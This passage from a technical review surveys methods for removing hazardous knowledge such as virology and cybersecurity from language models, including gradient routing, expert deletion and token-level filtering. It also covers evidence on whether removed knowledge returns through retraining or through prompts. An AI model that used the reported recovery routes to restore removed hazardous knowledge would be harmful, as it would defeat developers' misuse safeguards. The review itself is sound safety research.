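### Several removable subjects in one model

Gradient routing can also separate several subjects at once. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). The researchers added four modules to every layer of a model, each a group of neurons a tenth of the size of the main MLP layer. There was one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

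A text about virology always updates the virology module, and in GRAM's main experiment it also updated the shared weights half the time. This makes the separation less strict than in SGTM but helps the model learn the subject. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, a developer can keep or delete each module, which gives 16 versions of one model.

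Roland and colleagues measured performance by a compute ratio, roughly one minus the compute penalty above. A ratio of 1 means the model matches an ordinary model at the end of training, and 0.5 means it matches that model halfway through. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module lowered performance on its subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data, while general performance stayed close to normal. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one.

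Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data doesn't score zero on the missing subject. In a test on children's stories, a model that never saw stories about deadlines still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, compared with 0.61 for GRAM after a deletion. Most of the words in such a story would fit as well in any other, so a model can predict them without knowing the topic. No method can remove this shared knowledge without making the model worse at the other stories too.

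This may also explain a trend that Roland and colleagues found when they trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both GRAM and data filtering, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, and the two methods gave similar results at every size. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language from specialist text, which they can also learn from other text, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject. The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes because they trained only one model per method there.

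GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which treated all the unlabelled text as harmless. Absorption would explain the difference, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested that directly.

### How far the GRAM results go

Roland and colleagues tested whether the removed subjects would return by training the models on about half a million tokens from each subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, but the retraining undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model as uncertain as possible about the next word in forget-set text.

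This was a light test, because half a million tokens is just over 1% of the 40 million per subject in the original training data. Shilov and colleagues' model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology. Larger models recovered less, partly because models of every size were retrained on the same number of tokens, which made the retraining very short compared with the larger models' original training.

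Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They didn't test the models on practical tasks or study how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while most programming code stayed in the general data. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, which is weak evidence that it would be worse at finding flaws in code.

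Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary and hasn't used GRAM in its production models. It warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, and that the same problem affects data filtering. Exploiting software flaws could well be one of these abilities.

A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from material in its prompt. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues reply in an online discussion that a company hosting the model could still monitor the prompt, and that supplying so much material would make misuse more expensive.

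Researchers have since used gradient routing in larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, though the experiments concern unwanted behaviours rather than knowledge.

### Separating knowledge a model already has

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve the same separation in mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activates unusually often. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. The developer then deletes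 the new experts and applies RMU lightly to the rest of the model.

REX lowered the score of Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, from 83.2% to 32.4% on WMDP's biology questions and from 82.4% to 77.2% on MMLU. Across the three models tested, the ten MMLU subjects in biology and health made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU score, so most of the unintended loss was again in related knowledge.

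Moving the knowledge completely proved hard. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, presumably because much of the biology was still in the old experts and in weights that REX hadn't retrained. RMU then lowered the score to 29.6%.

Jin and colleagues then trained the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. Qwen3.5's biology score rose to 42.8% with REX, but from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. Intern-S2's score rose to 55.0% with REX.

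This comparison favours REX, because Jin and colleagues kept the new experts attached during the training and deleted them afterwards. Any biology knowledge that the training revived could collect in those experts and be deleted with them, whereas the models treated with RMU alone had no such experts. The result is useful to a developer who wants to train a model further before releasing it, but it is little evidence of what would happen if someone downloaded the finished model, without the new experts, and trained that.

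### Filtering words instead of documents

Developers can also reduce entanglement in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, including any harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

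Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from brief quotations in English documents. A document filter either leaves such passages in or deletes them along with all the text around them.

A small classifier finds the medical tokens. It was trained on a sample of text labeled using the features of a sparse autoencoder. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token because "virus", for example, may refer to an infection or a computer program. In one version of the filter, the model still reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

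Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters at many levels of strictness in models with 521 million parameters. Token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. In their largest models, the placeholder version of token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The one seven-thousandth estimate is probably very rough, because it is far outside the range of compute that their unfiltered models covered.

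The difference looked smaller on exam questions. Both kinds of filter brought scores on two sets of medical questions close to chance. Token filtering lowered scores further than document filtering on one of these sets and on MMLU's medical questions. It also slightly lowered biology scores but had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

Token filtering also made medicine slower to relearn. In the largest models, the placeholder version needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as an RMU model to match an unfiltered model. The version that read medical tokens without learning to predict them needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much larger, tenfold advantage for document filtering over earlier safeguards, perhaps because virology is easier to isolate by document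 than medicine is.

All of this depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more tokens, but the models then lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

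## Which measurements predict difficulty and return

Gradient routing and data filtering only help developers who decide what to remove before training. Anyone removing knowledge from an already trained model would like to know in advance how hard it will be and whether the knowledge will come back. Several groups have looked for measurements that predict this. Most of their evidence is correlational, but a few experiments changed one factor and held the others fixed, and those deserve more weight.

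### Comparing a fact's circuit with easy and hard cases

Cheng and colleagues designed their circuit-guided score to predict difficulty. To find the circuit behind an answer, they estimate how much each connection between two parts of the model contributes to it:

importance of a connection ≈ change in the sender's activity × slope of the answer's probability with respect to the receiver's activity.

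The change is the difference in the sender's activity when the question is altered or that activity is set to zero. A connection counts as 1 if it belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, so each circuit becomes a long list of ones and zeros.

The score also needs examples of easy and hard items. Cheng and colleagues ran trial unlearning with gradient difference and searched for the items that the model forgot most thoroughly and those it hardly forgot at all. They repeated the trials five times and kept only the items that came up every time. If s_easy and s_hard are the similarities between an item's circuit and the circuits of these two groups, then

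score = (1 − s_easy) ÷ [(1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard)].

An item with a similarity of 0.9 to the easy group and 0.6 to the hard group scores 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. If the similarities are swapped, it scores 0.8 and should be hard to unlearn.

The score's two reference groups come from the successes and failures of one unlearning algorithm, although Cheng and colleagues present the score as independent of the algorithm. When they reran the trials with UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.76.

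The main test used TOFU's invented authors and a Llama model with one billion parameters. The table shows results averaged over four unlearning methods. "Forgetting" is 100 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

| Forget set | Forgetting | Score on retained authors | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Low scores (easy) | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
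| TOFU's own choice | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| High scores (hard) | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

If all the sets started from the same level, performance on the retained authors fell by 0.69 points for each point of forgetting on the hard set and by 0.29 points on the easy one. But the paper gives only one starting level, and the model may simply have memorised the hard items better.

In a second test, on models that recommend films, the difference in damage was much larger. GPT-2 scored 53.3 on retained recommendations after unlearning a hard set and 80.9 after an easy one.

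### Early and late pathways

According to Cheng and colleagues, easy items use short pathways in the early and middle layers, while hard items use longer ones that run closer to the output. For example, the connection from MLP layer 2 to MLP layer 6 appears in 46.6% of easy circuits and 22.6% of hard ones. The direct connection from MLP layer 9 to the output appears in 20.0% of easy circuits and 36.0% of hard ones.

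The two groups differ in how often they use the same connections. Even the connections the paper lists as unique to one group appear in both. The comparison counts single connections, so it gives only indirect evidence about the length of whole pathways.

Easy circuits rely heavily on a few connections that many items share, while hard circuits spread over more connections that fewer items use. This would explain why easy items are easy to remove, since damage to a few connections can disrupt many of them at once. Cheng and colleagues read the spread of the hard circuits as a sign of entanglement, although "entangled" would normally suggest that these circuits share more with the other items, not less. Hard circuits might share more with retained knowledge, but the score doesn't measure that.

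Cheng and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The score has almost no correlation with the length of an item (−0.02), and the most common words in the easy and hard groups don't suggest different topics. The score also has a slight negative correlation (−0.27) with another measure of difficulty, by which an item is hard if its probability barely changes when the weights are nudged at random. Items that are hard by one measure therefore tend to be slightly easier by the other, whereas two good measures of the same fixed property should agree better.

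The choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of facts. UNDIAL scored 57.9 on the hard set, while gradient difference scored only 50.4 on the easy one. But UNDIAL also did far more damage, scoring 55.6 on the retained authors compared with 78.8 for gradient difference, so part of its advantage came from changing the model more.

Some facts are evidently harder to remove than others under a given method, and circuits help predict which. But Cheng and colleagues compared circuits without altering any, so their results don't show that a late or widely spread circuit makes a fact hard to remove. The evidence about what else a model loses is better, because Wybitul and colleagues changed how separate biology was from other subjects while keeping the articles the same. Entanglement between subjects seems to explain more about this collateral loss than about how hard a fact is to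 remove.

### Scoring a prompt by the names in it

An unlearned model may also leak its knowledge when questioned, without further training. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* tested whether entanglement predicts leakage, using maps of which names appear together. One map links 1,296 characters, places and other items from the Harry Potter novels, and another links 1,550 names from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010.

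Its main measure adds up the names in a prompt and gives more weight to those near the centre of the map:

score = sum over names of (times the name appears) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central name).

The central names include the main characters and the most frequently mentioned senators. If a prompt mentions Harry and a minor character two steps from the nearest central name, once each, its score is 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. Naming three more main characters raises the score to 4.72, even if the question stays the same.

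The score therefore depends on the prompt at least as much as on the fact. It also counts only links within the subject to be forgotten, so a high score doesn't mean that the fact is closely tied to anything the model should keep.

The study covered four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, and two unlearning methods. One was Eldan and Russinovich's method from *Who's Harry Potter?*, which teaches a model to continue a text as if it had never read the books. The other was gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. The table shows how the score correlated with the share of factual content in the replies.

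| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After the *Who's Harry Potter?* method | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The reversal under gradient ascent appeared for both subjects and all four models. The paper attributes it to well-connected facts sharing parameters with other facts in the forget set. Repetition could have the same effect without shared parameters, because a name that appears in many forget-set passages receives more unlearning updates than one that appears in a few. Borisiuk and colleagues similarly found that gradient ascent removed popular facts more thoroughly than rare ones.

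The correlation may also have survived the *Who's Harry Potter?* method because the method sometimes removed very little, and a model that answers nearly as before will show nearly the same pattern. On the senators, the method lowered the largest model's factual score only from 55.5% to 50.6%, whereas gradient ascent lowered it to 29.4%.

Both correlations are weak in any case. Even the strongest negative one, −0.25, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the replies.

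### What an AUC of 0.834 means

The researchers also trained statistical models to predict which prompts would get a factual reply. The best one reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.834 on prompts it had not seen. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a random prompt that got a factual reply than to a random prompt that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

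The predictor's inputs included the unlearning method, the size of the model, the subject and the style of the prompt as well as the entanglement scores, so this result doesn't show how well entanglement alone predicts leakage. A third of the cases also came from the original models, which answer more questions than the unlearned ones, and this difference raised the predictor's score.

Three related entanglement measures, each correlated at 0.97 or higher with the main one, reached an AUC of only about 0.51 when used alone. This is hardly better than guessing, partly because high scores go with better recall in some models and worse recall in others. A predictor trained on Harry Potter and tested on senators reached an AUC of 0.69, and the reverse reached 0.65. A developer predicting leaks in a new subject should expect an AUC closer to these than to 0.834.

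### Rewriting the prompts

To test whether entanglement causes leakage, the researchers rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts for each subject and asked them again.

| Change to the prompts | After the *Who's Harry Potter?* method | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High scores lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The effects are large and are in the same directions as the correlations. This is a real intervention, but it changes the wording of a prompt, not the stored knowledge.

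The rewriting also changed how much information the prompts contained. In one original prompt, Ted Kennedy voted against "the bill" because of its cost. The new version names a 2003 law on Medicare, the US health programme for older people, and lists three more senators. Another prompt lost detail when it was changed from naming four senators to mentioning "several senators" and unspecified climate legislation. A model can hardly recall facts about senators that the prompt no longer identifies. The paper checked that the old and new versions had similar meanings overall, but prompts with similar meanings can still test different facts.

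The starting values are also puzzling, because the high-scoring prompts started with a factual score of 0.37 and the low-scoring prompts with 0.13. If well-connected facts survive gradient ascent least often, the high-scoring prompts should have started with the lower score.

The scores are also uncertain because other language models estimated what percentage of each reply was factual without being given the correct answer. The tested model could therefore score well by repeating true details from a long prompt, even if it recalled nothing. The unlearning method and the prompts' wording explain more of these results than the entanglement of the facts does.

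### Four kinds of forgetting

Whether knowledge returns after further training is a separate question. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, by Xu and colleagues, sorts unlearning into four regimes, according to what happens to retained knowledge and whether brief retraining restores performance on the forget set.

| | Forget set recovers | Forget set doesn't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge mostly survives | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
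| Retained knowledge collapses | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

Developers want the irreversible, non-catastrophic kind. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never found it.

Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, unlearn 100 successive batches of research abstracts and computer code. They varied only the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and then retrained the model on the forgotten material. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

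| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning → after retraining | Retain set, after unlearning → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 1.7 times higher | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 10 times higher | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

Entanglement can't explain why recovery ranged from complete to almost none, because the links between these texts and the rest of the model's knowledge were the same at the start of every run. Gradient ascent gave the same pattern in five other models, with recovery at lower learning rates and hardly any at the highest.

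The retraining used the same texts the model had been made to forget, so school arithmetic is a better test of what the model still stored. At the middle learning rate, unlearning lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 39.6% to zero, and retraining on abstracts and code restored it to 39.9%. Those texts are unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic from scratch, so it must have kept the ability throughout, and the unlearning had temporarily disabled much more than its target.

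### Text, code and mathematics

Xu and colleagues call the abstracts and code a simple task and mathematical reasoning a complex one. They tested mathematics on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model, using a large collection of problems. At the middle learning rate, the model's GSM8K score fell from 80.1% to zero after six unlearning requests, and retraining brought it back to 77.8%. After 100 requests, retraining recovered nothing under any of the three methods tested, whereas Yi-6B had recovered fully from 100 requests about text and code.

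This could mean that mathematics is more fragile than text and code, but the comparison also involves different models and different kinds of test. Solving a problem takes several correct steps in a row, so a little damage can reduce the score to zero. Xu and colleagues also pooled the abstracts with the code, so the results don't show how text differs from code.

The mathematics tests also gave an odd result in one run, where unlearning mathematics by NPO raised the model's score on MATH, a harder set of problems, from 9.0% to 24.1%. MATH evidently measures something besides the knowledge NPO was meant to remove.

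### How much depends on the test

Xu and colleagues also found that how much knowledge they recovered depended on the method they used. In one version of Yi-6B, accuracy on the forget set had dropped to zero. Rewording the prompts, giving examples in the prompt or storing the weights at lower precision recovered at most 0.03%, but further training brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

The training material also mattered. Training on a sample of the forgotten texts a tenth the size of the full set raised accuracy to 67.3%, while the same amount of retained or unrelated text left it near zero. A full-sized set of unrelated text raised it to 65.7%. It is unclear how much of that was memory of the forgotten texts, because the study has no control model that never saw them.

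Xu and colleagues found one case that looked irreversible and non-catastrophic, using WAGLE, a method that changes only influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and rose only to 46.9% after retraining on retained text. Accuracy on the retain set ended at 58.3%, about seven points below its original level.

The word "seemingly" in "seemingly irreversible" is justified, because the retraining used a limited amount of retained text and none of the forgotten material. A model unlearned with ordinary gradient ascent also recovered only part of its knowledge under such limited retraining, but the knowledge came back readily under a stronger test.

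### A shared inhibitor

Deeb and Roger's results suggested that unrelated facts return together because unlearning suppressed them together. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call the shared mechanism behind this suppression an inhibitor and suggest that further training disables it.

To test the idea, Qian and colleagues tried to create several inhibitors. They randomly split the forget set into three parts, A, B and C. Their method first removes A while training the model to keep B and C, then removes A and B while keeping C, and finally removes all three. Retraining on C should undo only the last step and leave the earlier barriers around A in place, whereas retraining on A should undo all three steps because each one tried to suppress A.

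The table shows how accurately Zephyr-7B answered WMDP questions from one part after retraining on another. Guessing would score 25%.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Ordinary RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% |

Layering made A harder to recover but C slightly easier. Since Qian and colleagues divided the questions at random, A and C should have been about equally entangled with everything else. The difference came from the order of removal, which is good evidence that return depends on how unlearning was done. Another method, SimNPO, gave weaker protection that worked in both directions.

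The results are consistent with separate inhibitors, but the researchers didn't locate any in the seven-billion-parameter model. They came closer in a one-layer language model with a three-token vocabulary, where transplanting the attention weights from a layered model into an ordinary unlearned one gave it most of the protection. The protection also depends on the test. When the retraining material was in a different format, accuracy on A after retraining on C was 36% instead of 26%.

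### Changing the overlap directly

Qian and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in which researchers changed entanglement and then measured return. A classifier with 145 weights had to distinguish clusters of points on a plane from a scattered background. Some clusters belonged to sets A or B, which the classifier had to forget, and others belonged to a retain set.

When the researchers scattered the clusters at random, so that the three groups overlapped, retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93%. With layered unlearning, it rose only to 30%. When each group had its own region of the plane, accuracy on A recovered far less under every method. Using more clusters, which creates more overlap, increased the recovery.

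This supports the entanglement hypothesis for return, at least in a system where each weight covers a patch of the plane and neighbouring groups have to share weights. But the overlap between A and B changed along with their overlap with the retain set, so the return of A after training on B could depend entirely on the overlap between A and B. Applying a result from 145 weights to a model with several billion is also a very large extrapolation.

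### How far the weights move

Another explanation is that unlearning leaves the model too close to where it started. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain without the forget set. The retrained classifiers served as controls, which most experiments on language models lack.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make a classifier unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Its accuracy on these pictures fell to around 50%, close to that of a control model that had never seen them. The researchers then trained the unlearned classifier on only the pictures it was meant to retain. After several of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the control model's stayed at about 50%. The retained pictures could not have taught the classifier to recognise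 the forgotten ones, so unlearning must have left traces of them.

The test needed unusual pictures because a classifier will still recognise a typical picture of an aeroplane that it wasn't trained on, since the picture resembles so many others. Removing that ability would damage the classifier's knowledge of aeroplanes in general. Entanglement with the remaining data therefore limits what removal can achieve, even if it doesn't determine how fast a removed item returns. The same limit applies to facts that a language model can infer from other knowledge.

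For each method, Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u:

distance = √(sum over all weights of (θ_u − θ₀)²).

Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted recovery better. To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers also increased the distance deliberately. One method adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Another trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both made recovery much harder but also lowered accuracy on new pictures.

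But distance alone can't be the cause, because swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, moves the weights without changing what the network does or how it would respond to further training. Distance probably matters because these methods, in increasing it, also break up whatever stored the forgotten pictures.

The researchers also tested a more specific explanation, that unlearning is harder to reverse when accuracy drops sharply along the straight line from the original weights to the new ones. This drop occurs for a model retrained from scratch but not for the unlearning methods that were easiest to reverse. However, a method designed to create such a drop gave less protection than the two that increased distance.

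Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in hidden states. For each layer, they measured how far the average hidden state had moved along the two directions in which the original model's states varied most, then averaged this distance over the layers. In the gradient ascent runs on Yi-6B, the average distance was 9.6 and 11.5 at the two lower learning rates, where the knowledge returned, and 133.2 at the highest, where it didn't.

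The distance that unlearning moves the hidden states is a less reliable predictor of recovery when comparing different methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent moved the hidden states by 2.56, and retraining brought accuracy on the forget set back to 77.2%. NPO moved them by only 1.26, but retraining brought accuracy back to just 43.6%. A developer could use the distance to compare different strengths of one method on one model, but there is no general threshold beyond which knowledge stays gone.

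### Whether lasting removal requires damage

If small changes leave the knowledge intact and large ones wreck the model, lasting removal might need two stages, one that does substantial damage and another that repairs the abilities worth keeping. The main evidence for this is an experiment with distillation, which trains one model (the student) to copy the outputs of another (the teacher).

The teacher model in this experiment had never learned the unwanted subject. One student model started from the weights of a model that knew the subject, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to imitate the teacher almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained all three models on the subject, the first student learned it quickly, while the second learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the teacher.

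The students differed only in their starting weights, so this is an intervention and not just a correlation. It shows that two models can behave almost identically yet differ greatly in what further training restores.

The proposed remedy is to suppress the knowledge in one model, then distil that model into a new or heavily damaged one. The student is trained to copy the teacher's outputs, so it has little chance of inheriting the suppressed knowledge. According to the argument, damage is necessary for lasting removal but doesn't guarantee it, and the amount needed probably depends on the model and the knowledge.

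Much of the other evidence also links resistance to recovery with damage to other abilities. In the experiments on Yi-6B, gradient ascent prevented recovery only when it had also destroyed abilities the model was meant to keep. In the image classifiers, the methods that best prevented recovery left the classifiers with the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

Some results on language models don't fit well with the idea that removal lasts because it damages general performance. Layered RMU kept the loss of accuracy on retained questions to at most 10% and still protected part of the forget set. Singh and colleagues' JensUn resisted retraining with little loss of quality. Sondej and Yang found that forgetting lasted better when it came before any measurable damage, which is the reverse of what that idea implies.

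The two sides may partly mean different things by "damage." A method could break the connections that hold a few facts, especially obscure ones, without visibly affecting general performance. Removing a whole subject would require breaking many more connections, and the model would probably use more of them for other things. The tests behind these results also differ greatly in severity, and none of the milder methods has been tested against retraining as long as that used on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

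The strength and order of the unlearning explain whether knowledge returns better than any measured property of the knowledge does, and whether anyone notices that the knowledge is still there often depends on how severe the test is. Entanglement may still matter indirectly. If lasting removal requires a large change to the model, removing a subject that shares more with the rest of the model will do more damage to the rest, and a developer who wants to limit that damage may stop too early.
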